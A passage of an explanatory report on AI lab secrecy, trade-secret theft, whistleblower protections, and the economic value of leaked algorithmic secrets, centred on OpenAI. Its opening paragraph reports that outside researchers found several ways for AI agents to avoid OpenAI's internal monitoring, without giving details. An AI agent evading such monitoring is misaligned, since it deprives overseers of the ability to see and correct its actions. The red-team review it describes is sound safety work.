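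Review of a company's defenses raises a similar difficulty. The research groups METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, in a pilot from July 21 to August 11. According to METR's report, the vulnerabilities they found included several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. The researchers needed deep access to find this. A full description of an unrepaired gap would help an attacker, so OpenAI had a good reason to control when and how such findings were released.

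### The case for strict rules

The danger to a company like OpenAI is real. In October 2026 it disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne. It had also suffered the forum breach of 2023 and Hacktron's intrusion in July. Nobody can take back an architecture secret once it has reached the wrong person. Outside safety researchers talk to several laboratories and may have weaker security than the company whose secrets they hold.

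Trade-secret law gives OpenAI another reason to control what its staff share with outsiders, because defendants look for signs that a company protected its secrets carelessly, as Ding's lawyers did with Google. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator would normally rebut a claim of carelessness. But if OpenAI let its staff discuss designs with outsiders in disappearing messages, a future defendant could cite the practice as evidence. A rule that only approved people may share only approved material through approved channels is easy to defend in court and spares employees from guessing what is sensitive.

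OpenAI has not abandoned outside review. It said in October it was finalizing contracts with third-party assessors, but gave no date. Formal contracts would meet most of the legal concerns.

### The case that the rules deter warnings

Critics mainly object that staff discover some rules only by being fired. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out, and that OpenAI never gave him its reason in writing. The letter argues that if normal conduct can become grounds for sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is." Employees are then likely to avoid outside experts even when a conversation would be allowed. Wang warned colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups that they "could be next, without being told why."

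This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the warnings that employees never gave. The letter describes frightened colleagues but gives no numbers. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. Even if that is true, employees who don't know why it dismissed the three can't tell which behavior is safe, so the secrecy may discourage them from speaking up as much as the dismissals do.

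The critics also doubt that a company will choose adequate review of itself, since it decides which evaluators to hire, what they may see and when the contract ends. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to reduce METR's access. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's public promise of September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI could grant the second request without weakening its protection of secrets.

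In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a compromise in a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety call for right to warn*. They asked companies to let staff take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They wanted employees to be able to make confidential information about risks public only if other routes had failed. This works well for concerns that can be explained in general terms, but less well for a looped Transformer, where describing the risk would reveal the secret.

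### What whistleblower law covers

The federal immunity for confidential disclosures to government officials and lawyers applies only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover telling METR, Greenblatt or a newspaper. Using recurrent depth is also not illegal, so even a confidential report to an official might fall outside the immunity. The 2024 letter had made the broader point that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks of AI are not yet regulated.

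California has since narrowed the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Their reports are protected if made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate the problem. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

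The California law might protect a memo like Aschenbrenner's today, if its author had a safety role and reasonable grounds to think that weak security posed a catastrophic risk. The three researchers dismissed in 2026 could try to argue that OpenAI punished them for raising such a danger with their managers. They would have to point to a specific report, and OpenAI would cite the violations it says it found. But the law does not protect the conduct at the center of the dispute. An employee worried about a model's architecture may describe it to the attorney general, who probably has few people able to assess it, but the law does not protect the employee for describing it to METR, which has people who can assess it.

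## Whether leaked secrets helped rivals, and how laboratories responded

OpenAI's strict rules on what its staff may tell outsiders are easier to justify if rivals could gain a lot from its secrets. Some people in the field think a few secrets are worth as much as a vast number of extra chips. Others think competitors soon find most ideas on their own, and computing power and practical skill decide who leads.

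### Two views of what a secret is worth

Aschenbrenner made the strongest case for the first view in 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. In "Lock Down the Labs," part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* on the future of AI, he wrote that stealing American companies' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as making its computing cluster at least ten times larger.

Aschenbrenner's estimate starts from the rate at which better methods reduce the computing a model needs, which he put at half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. If American companies kept two years of improvements secret, a Chinese company without them would need about ten times as much computing to build an equal model (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). After four years it would need 100 times as much. His range of 10 to 100 times therefore covers two to four years of secrets, not one discovery. He thought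 US export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold, about as much as one year of leaked secrets would lower them.

At a 2025 event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code," according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said he was sure that people were trying to steal them and that "they may be succeeding." He gave no example, and he had a reason to stress the danger because he was asking for government help against espionage.

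The other view appeared in the leaked Google memo and in SemiAnalysis's claim that rivals could replicate GPT-4. Its most careful recent statement is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by copying them. Epoch AI accepts that ideas spread through gossip, hiring, and researchers who reconstruct a method from public information. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

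Epoch AI doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. A rival that learns a method still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders also learn from their competitors by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. If copying gave them complete recipes, they could skip most of those experiments.

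Researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka made a similar case on Lex Fridman's podcast. Lyall's summary in *State of AI in 2026* is that clever ideas spread quickly, while computing, budgets, focus and execution set the winners apart. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) likewise describes the leading companies as a single connected ecosystem, since top researchers keep moving between them.

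The two views conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's chips and lacks a method that halves the computing a model needs. Its effective computing power is a twentieth of the leader's, and stealing the method would raise that to a tenth. The theft would help as much as doubling the rival's chips, as Aschenbrenner would expect, but the rival still couldn't match the leader, as Epoch AI would expect. Amodei seems to hold both views, since he also argued that more chips produce a better model however efficient the methods become.

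Most of the remaining disagreement is about how long a secret lasts. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that Chinese AI researchers are innovative and that policy should not assume their progress comes only from theft. She also warned that American companies are vulnerable to intruders and insiders.

### A worked example

Take a method that halves the computing needed to train a model of a given quality. The company that discovers it saves half its training budget, but has an advantage only until its rivals find the method too. The value of keeping the secret is roughly:

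- Share of computing saved × yearly training budget × years until rivals find it

The budgets below cover the range of training costs that Amodei mentioned in 2025.

| Yearly training budget | Rivals find it in 3 months | In 1 year | In 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $12.5 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| $1 billion | $125 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $1.25 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

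By this measure, Amodei's $100 million figure is not extravagant. A company that spends $1 billion a year saves that much in about ten weeks. At $10 billion a year, a method that saves only 5% would save $100 million in the same time.

A thief gains less because it still has to get the method working. If a rival with a $1 billion budget needs three months to adapt a stolen description and train a model, stealing a method it would have found in six months anyway saves it three months, or $125 million. Stealing one it would have found within three months saves it nothing. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1. If it also needed three months to use a stolen description, stealing one on the day of the announcement would have saved it only about a month, though a theft a year earlier could have saved much more.

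The value of a stolen secret depends as much on the thief's budget as on the delay. A secret that halves training costs saves nothing for a startup with no cluster, so the owner's largest competitors are best placed to profit from a theft.

Secrecy can prolong the delay before rivals copy an AI capability, but probably not forever. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that copying a demonstrated capability usually gets cheaper over time, because chips and methods improve and more people learn how to do it.

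The example leaves out that companies usually spend the savings on a better model instead of keeping the money. It also leaves out the growth in computing used for the largest models, which has been about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, doubling a company's effective computing equals about five months of ordinary growth, so a rival without the method would fall about five months behind.

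Some discoveries also make a new kind of model possible, rather than making an existing kind cheaper. Aschenbrenner thought these would matter most. He expected developers to run short of good training text, and thought China would be stuck at that point without American breakthroughs in areas such as reinforcement learning. The percentage saved on training is a poor measure of such a secret's value, but the delay before rivals catch up still matters. For reasoning models, that delay was short.

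### How fast methods improve and rivals catch up

Estimates of yearly progress are fairly close but very uncertain. Amodei said that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold yearly reduction in the computing needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates of four- and fivefold based on models' capabilities, depending on which family of models is used. The 95% interval for the lower estimate runs from 1 (no progress) to 10. At fourfold a year, a secret that halves the computing needed equals six months of the whole field's progress.

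Much of the historical progress was never secret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing, to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer. It attributes most of the rest to the Chinchilla findings on how much data a model needs. Google's researchers published both. But outsiders can test only the methods they know about, and the period the paper covers ends at about the time the leading companies stopped publishing, so it is weak evidence about what those companies have discovered since.

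Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the secret part. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted an equation that divides each score into four parts:

- Performance = effect of computing + progress shared by all developers + the developer's own advantage + a remainder specific to the model

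Performance here is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and it rises by 0.79 with ten times as much computing power. That would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. A secret that halves the computing power needed is equivalent to doubling the computing power, which would raise the score only to about 56%.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attributed 80% to 90% of performance to computing power. The computing power used to train the best models had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while shared progress in methods had the effect of a 7.5-fold increase. Developers' own advantages mattered more for small models. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Colleagues can usually draw on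 the same secrets, so such large differences suggest much depends on how each team uses those secrets, or on how well the exam suits each model.

This is the best evidence that computing determines who leads, but it does not show that secrets are worth little. A leaked method that has spread to every developer appears in the equation as shared progress. The files Ding took from Google concerned how to make thousands of chips work together, and that knowledge counts as computing because it lets a company train a larger model. The computing figures for closed models must also be estimates, since companies do not always publish the details. OpenAI, for example, has not published the size or training data of GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample.

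In practice, rivals trail the leading models by less than a year on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, open models could be nearly eight months behind.

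A shortage of chips could account for China's whole lag. If computing power grows fivefold a year and methods improve three- to fourfold a year, effective computing power grows 15- to 20-fold a year. A company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then be nine or ten months behind even if it knew every method the leader used. The calculation is rough because some Chinese developers have more computing power than that, but it suggests that any American lead in secret methods is small.

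Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be years ahead by default if they could defend their secrets. A lag of seven months could mean that he overestimated the value of the secrets, or that they leaked, as he had warned they would.

### Why theft is hard to detect and its effects are hard to measure

The documented cases probably understate how much theft occurs and make thieves look clumsier than they are, because they include only thieves who were caught. Google found Ding's main uploads only because he had pitched a competing company in public. A more careful thief would not do that, and an engineer who memorizes a method leaves no upload to find.

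Aschenbrenner quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that American AI companies are "fully penetrated" and that China downloads their research and code every night. The heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI is some evidence against this assumption, at least for those two companies, because a developer with a nightly copy of OpenAI's results would have less to test.

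Companies that detect a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the breach of its staff forum. They may also have reasons to exaggerate a theft, such as winning government help, tighter chip controls or a lawsuit. The company that benefited has a strong incentive to say it developed the method independently.

It is hard to judge whether a leak helped a rival, mainly because nobody can observe what the rival would have done without it. A company that adopts a technique five months after another laboratory discovers it may have stolen it, hired someone who knew it, pieced it together from papers or run the right experiment. Several of these can be true at once. The same mistakes or the same arbitrary settings would be better evidence of copying than a similar technique, but they are usually visible only in internal code, which outsiders rarely see unless a court orders a company to hand it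 over.

### OpenAI's "information tenting"

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which cites that report, OpenAI controlled sensitive information more strictly and vetted staff more thoroughly, among other changes, and sped up these measures after DeepSeek released R1. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* also describes fingerprint scanners at office doors and computers that never connect to the internet.

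The main change for researchers was "information tenting," which confines a project to a small group. Only staff whom OpenAI has formally "read in" can see or discuss the work, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* that OpenAI had used the system while developing o1.

The press learned little about o1's method before its release, which is modest evidence that tenting works. Tenting reduces the number of people who can leak a secret and makes a leak easier to trace.

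Tenting did not stop The Information from publishing details of OpenAI's Garlic model in late 2025 and Astra's recurrent depth in 2026. In July 2026, Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's private code through an employee's connected accounts. Walls between teams gave little protection once an outsider could act as an employee. Tenting is also poorly suited to preventing the distillation alleged against DeepSeek, which would have required no access to OpenAI's staff or offices.

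### Security levels, vetting and government help

Several AI companies rate their own security or tie it to what their models can do, but these scales mainly concern the theft of finished models. Google DeepMind's framework had levels from 0 to 4, and according to Aschenbrenner, the company admitted in 2024 that it was at level 0. In 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's models were at the second level of its scale and approaching the third, which requires stronger protection against model theft. Outsiders cannot judge from either scale how well the company protects its research.

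*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines five levels of protection for research secrets, each matched to a level of attacker, and identifies 44 ways for attackers to obtain them. RAND considers such secrets harder to protect than model weights because they are spread across many people and places, and because a conversation or a visible screen can reveal them. The lower levels resemble what most leading companies may already do. The higher levels include limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some measures might take years and require government support.

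Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave companies to decide which secrets deserve protection by weighing each one's value against the burden of protecting it. The worked example suggests how they could do this. A method that rivals will probably find within three months rarely justifies years of restrictions on staff, but one that would take them two years to find might.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for better vetting of staff with access to sensitive AI systems. It argues that ordinary commercial checks, which typically cover criminal records and past jobs, are not enough. Government clearances also look into finances, foreign contacts, travel and social media. Such a check would probably have found nothing relevant when Google hired Ding in 2019, since his dealings with Chinese startups began three years later. Continued monitoring, which the paper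 also recommends, would have been more likely to detect them.

One paper estimates that AI companies could defend themselves against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones within two or three. Defending against a government with a billion-dollar budget would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market.

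The U.S. government has concentrated on distillation. In an April memorandum, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models and previewed steps to help companies defend themselves (CNAS, 2026). A House committee had unanimously approved a bill on model theft the day before. Earlier that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would share information about Chinese espionage, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Sharing accounts of attacks could help each company recognize later ones, but it does little to keep engineers from disclosing secrets.

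Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call the protection of algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped." No company has published data showing whether its measures reduce leaks. A fall in the number of known leaks could mean that protection has improved or that thieves have become better at avoiding detection.

### The costs to research and openness

City AM reported that tenting frustrated some teams at OpenAI and slowed collaboration. A researcher who can't hear about another group's failed experiment may repeat it. Banerjee and Aarne discuss similar problems with protecting the programs that filter training data. They warn that dividing the work among separate teams lowers productivity, which could make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system.

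Aschenbrenner argued that the country should accept such costs even if a single company would not. If security slowed every American company by 10%, he wrote, keeping 90% of the progress as a national advantage would still be better than having rivals steal everything. The 10% is only illustrative, but it allows a rough calculation. At the rate of progress he estimated, a company slowed by 10% would need about 12% more computing after one year to make up the difference, and 26% more after two. With a training budget of $1 billion, 26% is $260 million a year. That is about twice what the company would lose if a rival learned a halving secret three months early, so the security would have to prevent such leaks regularly to pay for itself.

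The national argument is stronger, because a slowdown that affects every American company equally gives none of them an advantage over the others. But the argument compares strong security with losing every secret at once. If rivals would find most of the methods within months anyway, the country would slow down just as much and keep much less than 90% of its advantage over them.

Aschenbrenner also pointed to quantitative trading firms, whose employees could reveal a valuable strategy in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. However, a trading firm in New York or Chicago can often use a non-compete agreement to pay a departing employee not to work for a competitor for a year, by which time the strategy may be out of date. AI companies in California cannot use non-compete agreements.

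Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model is safe. The forum post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that this loss is small because little of what people know about the risk of misaligned AI depends on the details of training, and open models reveal many of those details anyway. Astra's recurrent depth is a counterexample, since this design detail bears directly on safety.

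Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors examine companies' secret material and publish only their conclusions. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, but do not think outsiders should have to trust companies that are "checking their own homework." A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive information on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The audits would also cover information security, so a company could show that its defenses work without describing them to attackers. Each auditor would be another person who could leak the secrets, but companies already take that risk with financial auditors and potential buyers.
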